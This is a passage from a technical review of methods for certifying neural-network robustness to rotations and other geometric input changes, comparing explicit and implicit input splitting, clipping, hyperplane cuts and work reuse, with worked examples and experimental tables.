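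Complete clipping keeps the slanted edge instead of rounding the region up to a box. When the verifier bounds a neuron, it searches for the worst case only among inputs on the open side of the line. This requires solving a small linear program for each neuron, which Zhou and colleagues do with a specialised method on a graphics processor (GPU). In their comparison, a round took 0.0028 seconds with this method and 2.47 seconds with the commercial solver Gurobi, which was limited to ten iterations.

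Clipping also shortens the next cycle. The verifier can keep the linear bounds it has already derived for the hidden neurons and concretise them again over the smaller box, which narrows the pre-activation ranges without another full pass. For a network with three hidden layers, the largest of which has 4,096 neurons, Zhou and colleagues report that this takes 0.3 seconds per part, compared with 10 seconds for deriving the bounds afresh.

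They tested both methods on the three competition benchmarks they found hardest for input splitting. Besides lsnc, these were ACAS Xu, a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with five inputs each, and nn4sys, which covers networks for computer-system tasks such as database indexing. The table lists the total number of parts and the time spent on the properties the verifier proved.

| Benchmark | Clipping | Parts (millions) | Time (seconds) |
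|---|---|---|---|
| lsnc | None | 142.3 | 115 |
| lsnc | Relaxed, after splitting | 66.4 | 98 |
| lsnc | Complete | 5.3 | 84 |
| ACAS Xu | None | 7.2 | 281 |
| ACAS Xu | Relaxed, after splitting | 2.6 | 150 |
| ACAS Xu | Complete | 1.5 | 169 |
| nn4sys | None | 4.4 | 1,581 |
| nn4sys | Relaxed, after splitting | 2.3 | 1,166 |
| nn4sys | Complete | 2.1 | 2,846 |

The number of parts predicts running time poorly. On lsnc, complete clipping removed 96% of the parts but reduced the time by only 27%. On nn4sys, it removed half of the parts but took 80% longer, because the extra work on each part took more time than having fewer parts saved. Relaxed clipping removed fewer parts but saved time on all three benchmarks.

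On harder problems, complete clipping saved more time than it added. One task was to prove that a controller keeps a simulated quadrotor drone stable over a large range of states. Without clipping, α,β-CROWN did not finish within three days. With relaxed clipping, it needed 58 hours and 2.6 billion parts. With complete clipping, it needed 22 hours and 1.1 billion parts.

### Cutting at an angle

Most input splitting divides the range of one input at a time. But a ReLU usually switches on or off along a slanted line through the input space, and no number of these cuts follows that line exactly. Hjort and Rezine (2026), in *Hyperplane Input Space Cuts for Neural Network Verification*, illustrate this with a network that Mao and colleagues also used, x + ReLU(y − x), which outputs the larger of two numbers between 0 and 1. A verifier that keeps halving the range of x never proves that the output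 is at most 1, but a single cut along y = x is enough to prove it.

Their tool, DCut, finds such cuts from bounds the verifier has already computed. It picks an unstable neuron, takes the linear lower and upper bounds on that neuron's input, and cuts where they cross zero. If the bounds coincide, as they do for y − x, this gives two subproblems. If they differ, there can be a third subproblem between the two cuts, where the neuron is still unstable.

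Bound propagation works best on boxes, but a slanted part is not a box in the original inputs. DCut therefore switches to new coordinates in which the cut is parallel to a side. For the example, one new coordinate is proportional to y − x and the other to y + x. The box in these coordinates includes some points outside the original square, and the upper bound on the output stays at 1.5. But the ReLU's state on each side is now known, so DCut fixes it and runs the propagation again in the original coordinates. The bound then drops to exactly 1.

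On ACAS Xu, DCut needed up to a hundred times fewer splits than ReluVal, an older tool that cuts one input at a time. Each split takes longer, though, because DCut solves linear programs to check whether a cut leaves any inputs on each side and to find the new box. These programs are small because they involve only the inputs and the cuts made so far. Still, the results for complete clipping show that fewer splits do not necessarily make a proof faster.

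Slanted cuts could help when brightness and contrast change together, but not with rotation alone, because a single parameter can only be cut at a point. A pixel with value 0.9 becomes (1 + c) × 0.9 + b, where c is the change in contrast and b the change in brightness. It reaches its maximum of 1 along the slanted line 0.9c + b = 0.1, and a cut along that line would make the pixel's upper limit exact on both sides. Pixels with other values reach 1 along different lines, so one cut would not work for the whole image.

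### Reusing work between parts

Neighbouring parts of a range are similar. For example, a digit rotated by 10.4 degrees looks much like one rotated by 10, so a verifier that starts afresh on each part repeats much of its work. Fischer and colleagues avoid some of this repetition. They first build a template, a box of possible values at an intermediate layer for which the verifier has already proved that the remaining layers give the right label. They then pass each part through the network up to that layer. If all the values it can produce there lie inside the template, the part needs no further verification. Otherwise, verification continues as usual, so the method can still prove everything the verifier could prove without templates.

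To build a template for a range of angles, Fischer and colleagues rotate the image to the middle angle, let every pixel vary by the same amount, and search for the largest amount at which the proof succeeds. A part can fit inside the template at a later layer even if its images do not fit inside the original box of pixels. Fischer and colleagues suggest that this happens because the bounds get looser from layer to layer, which makes the template grow, and because the network maps similar images to increasingly similar values.

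The saving is limited because every part still has to pass through the layers before the template. If all layers take equally long, a template at layer 2 of a seven-layer network can speed up the proof by a factor of at most 3.5. Templates at later layers cover more parts but save less time on each.

On digits with rotations of up to 2 degrees and small changes in contrast and brightness, sharing cut the running time from 3.06 to 1.87 seconds with 4 parts, and from 38.50 to 13.38 seconds with 10. Going from 4 to 10 parts raised the share of images verified from 73% to 95%, but the running time grew much faster than the number of parts, with or without sharing. On the 200-part rotation test, one template covered 38% of the parts and cut the time from 11.79 to 9.15 seconds. Three templates covered 58.5% and cut it to 8.34 seconds, a 1.4-fold speed-up over using no templates.

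Elsaleh and colleagues reuse what a verifier learns about an input range when they verify the parts of that range. They use Marabou, a complete verifier that splits neurons within each input range. During its search, Marabou may prove that no counterexample has, say, neuron A active and neuron B inactive. This combination, called a conflict, holds on every part of the range too, because every input in a part is also in the full range. Marabou normally discards its conflicts when it times out and the range is split, but Elsaleh and colleagues keep them. When the search on a part makes neuron A active, a separate logic solver deduces that B must be active as well, so Marabou can skip the branch where B is inactive.

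On the 491 docking queries that needed splitting, this cut the average time from 84.1 to 43.9 seconds, a 1.92-fold speed-up, and the verifier solved all of them instead of 489. Each attempt averaged only 7.9 conflicts and 1.7 deductions, but a single deduction can save a lot of work if it comes early in the search, when the branch it removes is still large. The speed-up applies to this one family of problems with four input dimensions. Elsaleh and colleagues got a smaller speed-up, 1.35-fold, when they reused conflicts to find certified radii for handwritten digits.

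### Running many parts at once

The parts of a range do not depend on each other, so a verifier can process them side by side. Parallel hardware shortens the wait but leaves the total computation the same, and the additional processors cost money.

In *Provable Defense Against Geometric Transformations*, Yang, Laurel and colleagues (2022) combine parallel hardware with a kind of cycle that takes much less computation. Their verifier uses interval bounds, which are looser than linear bounds over the same range because they drop all information about how values depend on the angle. The verifier compensates by using many very narrow parts.

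Earlier verifiers for rotation used most of their running time to bound the rotated image, before analysing the network. The weights that determine how much each original pixel contributes to a rotated one depend on the angles and the size of the image, but not on its content. Yang and colleagues' verifier therefore computes the weights once for each part and applies them to a whole batch of images. It also skips the zero weights, which are typically more than 99% of the total.

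Their measurements help separate the two kinds of saving. Semantify-NN's routine took 33.1 seconds to compute interval bounds for a rotation on a batch of 256 MNIST images. The new routine took 0.25 seconds on an ordinary processor with one image at a time, which is about 130 times faster without parallel hardware. Running the whole batch on a GPU cut the time to 0.0029 seconds. This further speedup, by a factor of about 86, comes partly from the GPU and partly from batching, which avoids recomputing the same weights for every image.

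The table below gives the number of parts per image implied by the part widths that Yang and colleagues used. A parameter that they list but whose range they did not split does not increase the count.

| Images | Change | Parts per image | Time per image (seconds) | Time per part (microseconds) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Rotation, ±30° | 240 | 0.00045 | 1.9 |
| MNIST | Scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 3,200 | 0.0048 | 1.5 |
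| MNIST | Shift by up to 2 pixels in each direction | 6,400 | 0.0090 | 1.4 |
| MNIST | Shear, rotation, scaling, contrast, brightness | 16,384 | 0.024 | 1.5 |
| CIFAR-10 | Scaling, rotation, contrast, brightness | 640,000 | 2.725 | 4.3 |

The time per part on MNIST hardly changes as the number of parts grows from 240 to 16,384. The GPU processes each part very quickly, but the total time is still proportional to the number of parts, which multiplies with every added parameter. In the CIFAR-10 test, the verifier cut scaling and rotation into 400 intervals each and contrast into 4, which gave 640,000 parts. It processed them in under three seconds, whereas Mohapatra and colleagues considered 40,000 parts infeasible.

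These speeds depend on how the network was trained. Interval bounds are too loose for most ordinary networks, so Yang and colleagues train theirs to give tight ones. Each training step uses one narrow interval at a random position, because including every part in the training objective would be too slow. The step applies that interval to a whole batch of images and penalises the network if the interval bounds allow a wrong label. Over many steps, these intervals cover the whole range.

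For MNIST shifts, the resulting network classified 99.2% of the test images correctly, and the verifier certified 89.8%. A network trained on shifted images with adversarial changes was slightly more accurate, at 99.4%, but the same verifier certified none of its images. For rotations of CIFAR-10 images by up to 10 degrees, the verifier certified 63.2% of images with the first training method and 38.8% with the second. Using narrower parts than Yang and colleagues chose brought little further gain.

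The training also complicates Yang and colleagues' comparison of their verifier with DeepG, an earlier verifier that bounds each pixel by linear functions of the parameters. On the CIFAR-10 rotations, DeepG took 78 seconds per image and theirs took 0.47 seconds, and each certified 65 of the same 100 images. But the two verifiers ran on networks trained by different methods, so the results reflect both training and verification. They do not show that interval bounds on many narrow parts can replace linear bounds on a network already trained in the usual way.

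## How does implicit splitting put many sub-intervals through one certification cycle?

Explicit splitting runs a full certification cycle for each part of the input range. Most of the computation in a cycle is back-substitution, which multiplies the network's weights by the slopes of the relaxation lines, layer by layer. The weights are the same for every part, but the lines differ. If all the parts used the same lines, the verifier could do the back-substitution once and apply the result to each part.

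In implicit splitting, Mohapatra and colleagues divide a range of angles into sub-intervals, compute every neuron's pre-activation range separately on each, and then choose for each neuron a single pair of lines that is valid on all the sub-intervals.

### The algorithm

The verifier starts with one explicit interval, for example half a degree of rotation, and cuts it into S sub-intervals.

1. It bounds the rotation layer on each sub-interval. Every pixel of the rotated image gets its own upper and lower line, as functions of the angle, on each of the S sub-intervals.
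2. For each neuron in the classifier's first layer, it combines these lines using the neuron's weights and concretises the result on each sub-interval. This gives S pre-activation ranges, [l₁, u₁] to [l_S, u_S].
3. It merges them. The merged range runs from the lowest of the lower limits to the highest of the upper limits.
4. It builds one pair of lines for the neuron's activation function over the merged range.
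5. It moves to the next layer and substitutes back to the pixels once, using the shared lines. It then concretises on each sub-interval, merges the S ranges and builds the next set of lines. It repeats this for every layer.
6. At the output, it does the same for the margin. This gives S lower bounds, and the smallest is the bound for the whole explicit interval.

The sub-intervals share the lines for the classifier's activation functions, but each has its own lines for the rotation layer because the pixel weights are the most strongly curved functions in the computation. Mohapatra and colleagues plot one such weight over a range of 2 degrees, and the lines for 20 sub-intervals of 0.1 degrees follow it closely. On the smooth parts of the curve, dividing the width by 20 reduces the largest possible error by a factor of 400.

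In step 5, the separation between shared and individual work comes from the form of the bound. After back-substitution, the upper bound on a neuron is a weighted sum of pixel values,

a₁x₁ + a₂x₂ + … + a_Px_P + c,

where P is the number of pixels. The coefficients and the constant are the same for all sub-intervals. On each sub-interval, the verifier replaces each pixel by its upper or lower line there, depending on the sign of its coefficient. The sum becomes a single line in the angle, which the verifier concretises over that sub-interval.

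Mohapatra and colleagues write the shared part as three matrices for each layer, A, T and H. These come from Fast-Lin, the verifier introduced in *Towards Fast Computation of Certified Robustness for ReLU Networks* (2018). Fast-Lin gives each unstable neuron two parallel lines, so the upper and lower bounds use the same matrix of coefficients, A. T and H hold the offsets, which differ between the two bounds. The idea also works with CROWN, which chooses the lower slope separately and so needs different coefficients for the two bounds. CROWN can compute both sets once and use them on every sub-interval.

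### Why the result is sound

A relaxation built for a wide range remains valid on any narrower range inside it. If the lines in all the earlier layers are valid for every angle in the explicit interval, then a neuron's range on each sub-interval contains every value the neuron takes there, and the merged range contains every value it takes across the whole explicit interval.

The ReLU's upper line, u(x − l)/(u − l), is valid for every x between l and u. Where x is negative, the line only has to be at least 0, and it is, because x is at least l. Where x is positive, the line has to be at least x, which simplifies to x ≤ u. Singh and colleagues use this argument to prove that DeepPoly's ReLU bounds are sound. The argument depends only on the neuron's value, not on the angle that produced it, so the new lines are also valid for every angle. The same reasoning applies to each later layer, up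 to the output.

As with explicit splitting, the sub-intervals must cover the explicit interval without gaps. Each of the S output bounds is valid for its own sub-interval, so a failed cycle can still prove the property at some of the angles.

Taking the lowest and highest limits discards the information about which values belong to which angles. A neuron may be positive throughout one half of the interval and negative throughout the other. On each half alone it would be stable, with no relaxation error, but the merged range contains zero, so both halves get the sloped upper line of an unstable neuron. With one parameter, the merge adds no values outside the sub-intervals' own ranges. Neighbouring sub-intervals share an end angle, and the neuron's true value at that angle lies in both of their ranges, so the ranges overlap and together fill the merged range.

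### A worked example

Take a parameter t between −1 and 1 and an "image" of two pixels, p = t² and q = t. The classifier has one ReLU neuron, whose input is z = p − q = t² − t, and one output,

f = ReLU(z) + 2q = ReLU(t² − t) + 2t.

We want to bound f from above. Its true maximum is 2, at t = 1. For negative t, z is positive and f equals t² + t, which is at most 0. For t between 0 and 1, z is at most 0, so the ReLU returns 0 and f equals 2t.

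The function t² stands in for the rotation layer. The verifier bounds it from above by its chord and from below by its tangent at the midpoint of the range. The ReLU has a positive coefficient in f, so only its upper line affects the result.

**No split.** On [−1, 1], the chord gives t² ≤ 1 and the tangent at 0 gives t² ≥ 0. So z lies between −t and 1 − t, and its range is [−1, 2]. The ReLU's upper line over this range is 2(z + 1)/3. Substituting z ≤ 1 − t gives

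f ≤ 2(2 − t)/3 + 2t = 4(1 + t)/3,

which is largest at t = 1, where it equals 2.667.

With implicit splitting into two sub-intervals, the chord on [−1, 0] is −t and the tangent at −0.5 is −t − 0.25. This puts z between −2t − 0.25 and −2t, so its range is [−0.25, 2]. On [0, 1], the chord is t and the tangent at 0.5 is t − 0.25. The t terms cancel, so the range of z is [−0.25, 0].

The merged range is [−0.25, 2], and the shared upper line is 8(z + 0.25)/9. On [0, 1], z is at most 0, so f is at most 0.222 + 2t, which reaches 2.222 at t = 1. On [−1, 0], z is at most −2t, so f is at most 2(1 + t)/9, which reaches 0.222 at t = 0. The bound for the whole range is the larger of the two, 2.222.

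With two explicit intervals, the ranges of z are the same as before, but each half has its own ReLU line. On [0, 1], the range is [−0.25, 0], so the neuron is stable, the ReLU is exactly 0, and f is at most 2. On [−1, 0], the range is [−0.25, 2], as in the merged case, so the bound is again 0.222. The result is 2.000, the true maximum.

Both methods use the same information about z on [0, 1]. Implicit splitting gives the looser bound only because its ReLU line must also be valid at t = −1, where z reaches 2. At z = 0, that line is at 0.222 instead of 0. Splitting implicitly into two still removes two-thirds of the excess in one cycle, reducing it from 0.667 to 0.222.

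**Four sub-intervals, implicit.** The parts now have the following ranges.

| Sub-interval of t | Range of z | Neuron on its own |
|---|---|---|
| −1 to −0.5 | 0.6875 to 2 | Stable, ReLU(z) = z |
| −0.5 to 0 | −0.0625 to 0.75 | Unstable |
| 0 to 0.5 | −0.3125 to 0 | Stable, ReLU(z) = 0 |
| 0.5 to 1 | −0.3125 to 0 | Stable, ReLU(z) = 0 |

If each of the four sub-intervals had its own line, the neuron would be stable on three of them. The merged range is [−0.3125, 2], so all four share the upper line for an unstable neuron. This line equals 0.270 at z = 0, and the bound on f is 2.270.

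This is worse than the 2.222 from two sub-intervals, even though the sub-intervals are narrower, because of where the tangents touch the curve. The true minimum of z is −0.25, at t = 0.5. With two sub-intervals, 0.5 is the midpoint of [0, 1], so the tangent touches the curve where z is lowest and the lower limit is exact. With four, 0.5 is a boundary between sub-intervals. The nearest tangents touch the curve at 0.25 and 0.75, and at 0.5 both are 0.25² = 0.0625 below it. The lower limit drops to −0.3125, which raises the shared line.

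With eight sub-intervals, 0.5 is still a boundary, but the nearest midpoints are only 0.125 away, so the tangents are 0.0156 too low there. The merged range is [−0.2656, 2], and the bound is 2.234. With six, 0.5 is a midpoint again and the bound returns to 2.222. A verifier could avoid the looser bound by keeping the lower limit of −0.25 that it found with two sub-intervals, which stays valid however finely it splits the range afterwards.

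| Method | Parts | Range used for the ReLU | Upper bound on f |
|---|---|---|---|
| No split | 1 | [−1, 2] | 2.667 |
| Implicit | 2 | [−0.25, 2] | 2.222 |
| Implicit | 4 | [−0.3125, 2] | 2.270 |
| Implicit | 8 | [−0.2656, 2] | 2.234 |
| Implicit | No limit | [−0.25, 2] | 2.222 |
| Explicit | 2 | [−0.25, 2] and [−0.25, 0] | 2.000 |

Every bound in the table except the last equals 2 + 2|l|/(2 + |l|), where [l, 2] is the verifier's range for z. The chord is exact at the ends of a range, so at t = 1 it always limits z to at most 0. At that point, 2t contributes 2, and the ReLU's line contributes its height at z = 0, which is 2|l|/(2 + |l|). Splitting can therefore improve the bound only by raising l, and l cannot rise above −0.25 because z takes that value. The bound cannot fall below 2 + 0.5/2.25, or about 2.222, however many sub-intervals the verifier uses.

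In a deeper network, the excess would carry over into the next layer. Suppose f fed a second ReLU and the verifier used two sub-intervals. It would then also need a lower bound on f. The merged range of z extends further above zero than below, so CROWN's rule picks y = z as the first ReLU's lower line, which gives f ≥ −0.25 on both halves. The ranges of f are [−0.25, 0.222] on the left and [−0.25, 2.222] on the right. They merge into [−0.25, 2.222], so the second neuron is unstable. At t = 0 on the right half, the first shared line bounds f above by 0.222, and the second raises the bound on ReLU(f) to 0.424, although the true value is 0. With explicit splitting, the verifier finds that f = 2t on the right half, so the second neuron is stable there as well and the bound is exact.

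### Merging at the input or at every layer

Singh and colleagues had already used a form of merging to verify rotations with DeepPoly in 2019. They divided the range of angles into batches and each batch into parts. For each part, they computed an interval for every pixel of the rotated image. They then took the smallest box that contained the intervals for all the parts in a batch, and ran the network analysis once on that box. With n batches of m parts each, they bounded the rotation nm times but analysed the network only n times.

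Like implicit splitting, the method of Singh and colleagues uses narrow ranges for the rotation without analysing the network separately for each one. It merges the ranges once, before the network, and the analysis then treats the pixels as independent. Implicit splitting merges each neuron's ranges at every layer, but only to choose the lines. It keeps the pixel bounds for each sub-interval and uses them whenever it concretises.

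Suppose a bright spot moves from one pixel to its neighbour, so that the pixel values are θ and 1 − θ, with θ between 0 and 1, and a neuron adds them. The true sum is always 1. To isolate the effect of the merge, suppose also that the verifier uses only intervals for the pixels and splits the range of θ into ten equal parts. On the part from 0.3 to 0.4, the pixels lie in [0.3, 0.4] and [0.6, 0.7], so the sum lies in [0.9, 1.1]. The other parts give the same range, so merging at the neuron leaves it at [0.9, 1.1]. If the verifier merges at the input instead, each pixel's interval becomes [0, 1], and the range for the sum widens to [0, 2]. Using a thousand parts would shrink the range to [0.999, 1.001] when merging at the neuron, but would leave it at [0, 2] when merging at the input.

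In the worked example, too, if the verifier merges the pixels p and q into a box, p lies in [0, 1] and q in [−1, 1], however many parts there are. The range of z is then [−1, 2], and the bound on f is 2.667, the same as without splitting.

In Singh and colleagues' method, splitting within a batch still helps because interval arithmetic over a wide range of angles overestimates how much a pixel can change. The formula for a rotated pixel uses the angle several times, and interval arithmetic lets each use take a different angle from the range. Splitting the range into narrow parts limits this error, so the merged box comes closer to the true range of each pixel, though it can never be smaller than those true ranges.

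Singh and colleagues compute each interval in two ways and keep the overlap. They use ordinary interval arithmetic, and they also use the fact that a rotated pixel must lie between the darkest and the brightest of the pixels it blends. This gives their intervals an advantage over the lines in Semantify-NN, which can allow a pixel to be brighter than anything in the original image. A verifier could apply both the intervals and the lines on each sub-interval and use whichever bound is tighter when it concretises.

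### What one shared cycle costs

Sharing the matrices means the verifier doesn't have to build them separately for each of the S sub-intervals, but it still has to concretise every neuron's bounds S times. Mohapatra and colleagues say that sharing cuts the computation from a factor of S to a factor of 1 when S is large, which is true only of building the matrices.

An estimate of the overhead follows from the running time that Zhang and colleagues give for CROWN. For a network of m layers with n neurons each, building the coefficients takes on the order of m²n³ operations. Concretising one neuron on one sub-interval means adding up one term for each pixel. If the image has about as many pixels as a layer has neurons, this takes about n operations. For mn neurons and S sub-intervals, the total is on the order of mn²S. Dividing the second figure by the first gives

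overhead ≈ S/(mn).

With 100 sub-intervals and three layers of 1,024 neurons, the estimated overhead of implicit splitting is 100/3,072, or about 3% of a cycle. Explicit splitting into 100 parts would take 100 cycles, while implicit splitting would take about 1.03. For six layers of 2,048 neurons, the overhead falls to 0.8%.

These figures are rough because the formulas leave out constant factors, which matter in a shallow network. Bounding layers one, two and three takes zero, one and two products of large matrices, a total of three rather than the nine given by m². Using this count triples the estimated overhead to about 10%. Adding up both a slope and an intercept for each pixel's line doubles it again, to about 20%. Even so, the verifier does the work of 1.2 cycles rather than 100. Depending on the count used, the concretisation would take as much computation as the rest of the cycle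 at somewhere between 500 and 3,000 sub-intervals. Mohapatra and colleagues describe the overhead as very small but give no running times for their rotation experiments.

Storing the lines for every sub-interval takes little memory. For a 28-by-28 image, the verifier stores two lines for each of the 784 pixels on each sub-interval, with two numbers per line. With 100 sub-intervals, that is 313,600 numbers, less than a third of the roughly one million weights between two layers of 1,024 neurons.

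The estimate leaves out the rotation layer, which the verifier must bound again for every sub-interval. This layer has an angle-dependent weight for each of the 784 × 784 = 614,656 pairs of original and rotated pixels. Bounding it dominated the running time of earlier rotation verifiers, and neither implicit splitting nor explicit splitting with the same number of parts reduces that time. For a small classifier, the total speedup can therefore be much less than S-fold, unless the verifier reuses the weight bounds across many images, as Yang and colleagues do.

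*Semantify-NN*, the published code for the method (Mohapatra, Weng and colleagues, 2020), sets the two kinds of splitting separately. Its example command for rotation uses explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees with 100 sub-intervals in each, so each sub-interval is 0.005 degrees wide. Covering 100 degrees then takes 200 certification cycles, instead of the 20,000 needed if every sub-interval had its own cycle. The command for hue, saturation and lightness sets the width of the explicit intervals but has no setting for sub-intervals. The code handles only fully connected networks, which the estimate of S/(mn) assumes, although the paper also reports results for convolutional networks.

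## How much of the gain did implicit splitting recover in experiments?

The experimental evidence on implicit splitting comes from two papers about image rotation, from 2019 and 2020. In both, splitting a wide range of angles into sub-intervals alone certified little or nothing, while combining sub-intervals with explicit intervals worked well. The combination came close to the best possible result on small networks for handwritten digits and traffic signs, but not on CIFAR-10. The samples are small, with one image in the first paper and 200 and 10 images in the second paper's two experiments.

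### One digit turned through 110 degrees

Singh and colleagues tested their version, which merges the pixel ranges before passing them to the network, on a single MNIST image of a 3 and a network with 610 hidden neurons in six layers. They let each pixel vary by up to 0.001 and then rotated the image by any angle from −45 to 65 degrees. They split this 110-degree range in four different ways.

| Explicit intervals | Sub-intervals in each | Time to bound the rotation | Time to analyse the network | Proved? |
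|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.5 s | 1.9 s | No |
| 1 | 10,000 | 22.2 s | 1.8 s | No |
| 220 | 1 | 1.2 s | 5 min 51 s | No |
| 220 | 300 | 2 min 29 s | 5 min 30 s | Yes |

In the second attempt, each sub-interval covered only 0.011 degrees, so the verifier bounded every pixel accurately. But the single box that held all the sub-intervals also contained many images that no rotation produces, and the proof failed. The third attempt used explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees without sub-intervals, and interval arithmetic gave some pixels too wide a range. Adding 300 sub-intervals to each explicit interval fixed this and increased the total time by only 36%, from just under six minutes to about eight.

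The increase is small because bounding the rotation takes much less time than analysing the network. In the successful attempt, 220 network analyses took 330 seconds (1.5 seconds each), while bounding the rotation over 66,000 sub-intervals took 149 seconds (2.3 milliseconds each). Analysing the network separately for every sub-interval would have taken about 27 hours.

That comparison probably overstates the saving, because explicit splitting may not need parts that narrow. Singh and colleagues found that parts of 0.5 degrees fail without sub-intervals, but they don't report trying narrower ones. The verifier could have run about 300 explicit parts of 0.37 degrees each in eight minutes, and if those had been enough, the sub-intervals would have saved no time.

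Success on one image is also weak evidence that the method works on others. Balunović, Baader and colleagues (2019), in *Certifying Geometric Robustness of Neural Networks*, used the same interval method as a baseline for their own verifier, DeepG. They tested both on the images that the network classified correctly out of 100 drawn from the test set. For rotations of up to 30 degrees in either direction, the interval method certified 7.1% of the MNIST images and DeepG certified 87.8%. On CIFAR-10, with rotations of up to 10 degrees, the figures were 28.4% and 87.8%. Both methods passed their pixel bounds to DeepPoly, so the interval method probably did worse because its box of pixel intervals doesn't capture how the pixels depend on the angle.

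### Sub-intervals alone and in combination

Semantify-NN keeps that dependence because it merges ranges at each neuron rather than at the input. Mohapatra and colleagues tested it on 200 random images per network, checking each image against one randomly chosen rival class. They first looked for the largest angle that a single cycle could certify with 1, 5 or 10 sub-intervals. They then combined explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees with 100 sub-intervals in each. The table gives average angles in degrees. The second-to-last column gives the angle at which a grid search first found an error, and the last column gives the combined result as a share of that angle.

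| Network | 1 sub-interval | 5 | 10 | Combined | Error found at | Share of limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 2 layers of 1,024 | 0.627 | 1.505 | 2.515 | 46.24 | 51.42 | 90% |
| The same, adversarially trained | 1.376 | 2.253 | 2.866 | 45.49 | 46.02 | 99% |
| MNIST, 3 layers of 1,024 | 0.486 | 1.177 | 1.974 | 48.47 | 49.76 | 97% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | 0.256 | 0.644 | 1.129 | 46.63 | 48.75 | 96% |
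| MNIST, convolutional (LeNet) | 0.171 | 0.397 | 0.652 | 43.33 | 48.00 | 90% |
| MNIST, convolutional (other) | 0.437 | 0.952 | 1.447 | 49.20 | 54.61 | 90% |
| CIFAR-10, 5 layers of 2,048 | 0.006 | 0.016 | 0.033 | 14.81 | 37.53 | 39% |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional | 0.008 | 0.021 | 0.042 | 10.65 | 30.81 | 35% |
| GTSRB, 4 layers of 256 | 0.041 | 0.104 | 0.206 | 31.53 | 33.43 | 94% |

With no explicit intervals, ten sub-intervals certified about four times the angle that a single sub-interval did on most of the MNIST networks, and about five times on CIFAR-10 and GTSRB. The factor would be ten if sharing a cycle had no drawback and every new sub-interval were as easy to certify as the first. The best of these results, 2.866 degrees, is only 6% of the limit for that network.

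The combination did far better. For the first network in the table, it certified 46 degrees in about 92 cycles, covering some 9,200 sub-intervals. On the MNIST and GTSRB networks, it reached at least 90% of the limit.

The adversarially trained network came closest to its limit. Adversarial training, which exposes a network to the most damaging small pixel changes, more than doubled the angle that the verifier could certify without splitting. But the grid search found errors at smaller angles on this network than on the ordinary one, so on average the training made the network easier to verify without making it more robust to rotation.

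On CIFAR-10, the combination left more than 60% of the range below the limit uncertified. One likely reason is that Mohapatra and colleagues used the same widths for every network, including sub-intervals of 0.005 degrees. Without any splitting, a cycle could certify 0.627 degrees on the first MNIST network, about 125 times the sub-interval width, and 0.041 degrees on GTSRB, about eight times. On the CIFAR-10 networks it could certify only 0.006 and 0.008 degrees, less than twice the sub-interval width. Narrower explicit intervals might have certified more of the range, but the paper reports the combination at only one setting.

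The grid search probably accounts for little of the gap. Its steps were about as small as the sub-intervals, so it could miss only errors that occurred over a very narrow range of angles.

Each certified angle in this table covers only one rival class. For example, a certificate of 46 degrees for a 3 against the class 8 doesn't rule out the network classifying the digit as a 5 at 20 degrees. The grid search used the same single rival, so comparing the certificate with the limit is still fair.

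### Ten images at different widths

The table above doesn't separate the contributions of the two kinds of splitting, because it has no result for 0.5-degree explicit intervals without sub-intervals. An appendix to the same paper provides the missing results for the MNIST network with three layers of 1,024 neurons. Mohapatra and colleagues varied the width of the explicit intervals from 0.3 to 3 degrees and the number of sub-intervals from 1 to 20, using ten images. The average certified angles for three of the eight widths follow.

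| Width of explicit intervals | 1 sub-interval | 5 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3° | 0.27 | 50.0 | 50.09 | 50.12 | 50.18 | 50.24 |
| 1.0° | 0 | 30.2 | 40.0 | 40.0 | 50.0 | 50.2 |
| 3.0° | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.9 | 30.0 |

At 0.3 degrees, nearly all of the gain comes with the first five sub-intervals, and the next fifteen add only a quarter of a degree. At 1 degree, the certified angle grows up to 15 sub-intervals and then levels off. At 3 degrees, ten sub-intervals achieve nothing. The certified angle then jumps from 0.9 to 30 degrees between 15 and 20 sub-intervals. The experiment ends at 20, so more sub-intervals might have helped.

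Without sub-intervals, explicit intervals of 0.5 degrees or wider certified nothing. At 0.5 degrees, the width used in the 200-image experiment, the average was 0 with one sub-interval, 40.0 with five and 50.2 with twenty. The sub-intervals were therefore essential to the combined result on this network.

The full results also allow a more direct test of how much sharing a cycle reduces the certified angle. If sharing had no effect, the angle would depend only on the width of the sub-intervals. Several settings in the appendix have sub-intervals of the same width but explicit intervals of different widths, so they differ in how many sub-intervals share a cycle.

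| Width of sub-intervals | Width of explicit intervals | Average certified angle |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05° | 0.5° / 1.0° | 50.0 / 50.2 |
| 0.1° | 0.5° / 0.8° / 1.0° / 1.5° / 2.0° | 40.0 in all five |
| 0.15° | 1.2° / 1.5° / 3.0° | 40.0 / 40.0 / 30.0 |
| 0.2° | 1.0° / 2.0° / 3.0° | 30.2 / 30.0 / 0.9 |
| 0.3° | 0.3° / 1.5° / 3.0° | 0.27 / 0 / 0 |

With sub-intervals of 0.1 degrees, the result is the same whether 5 or 20 of them share a cycle, but covering 100 degrees takes 200 cycles with 5 and only 50 with 20. On these images, sharing barely worsened the result up to an explicit width of 2 degrees. At 3 degrees, with sub-intervals of 0.2 degrees, the average drops from 30 degrees to 0.9.

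This comparison doesn't include explicit splitting into parts of 0.1 degrees, each with its own cycle, which would show the full gain available at this width. Explicit splitting alone certified anything only at a width of 0.3 degrees, where the average was just 0.27. The appendix therefore shows that putting more sub-intervals into each cycle often loses nothing, but it doesn't show how the results compare with a separate cycle for every sub-interval.

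### Why the averages move in steps of ten

Most of the averages in the appendix are close to a multiple of ten degrees. Each average covers ten images, so a 10-degree increase in the average is a 100-degree increase in the total. The simplest explanation is that the search stopped at 100 degrees and each image either passed all the way to that limit or failed almost immediately.

All 48 averages fit this reading. For example, an average of 10.6 degrees with explicit intervals of 1.2 degrees means a total of 106 degrees, which is one image at 100 degrees plus five intervals. An average of 30.15 degrees with intervals of 1.5 degrees means three images at 100 degrees plus one interval. This reading is inferred from the averages because the paper gives no results for individual images.

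If it is right, the difference between 40 and 50 degrees is a single image, and the five identical results at 0.1 degrees mean that four images out of ten passed each time. This is much weaker evidence than five matching averages would be, because a small loss from sharing a cycle could easily go unnoticed unless it made an image fail.

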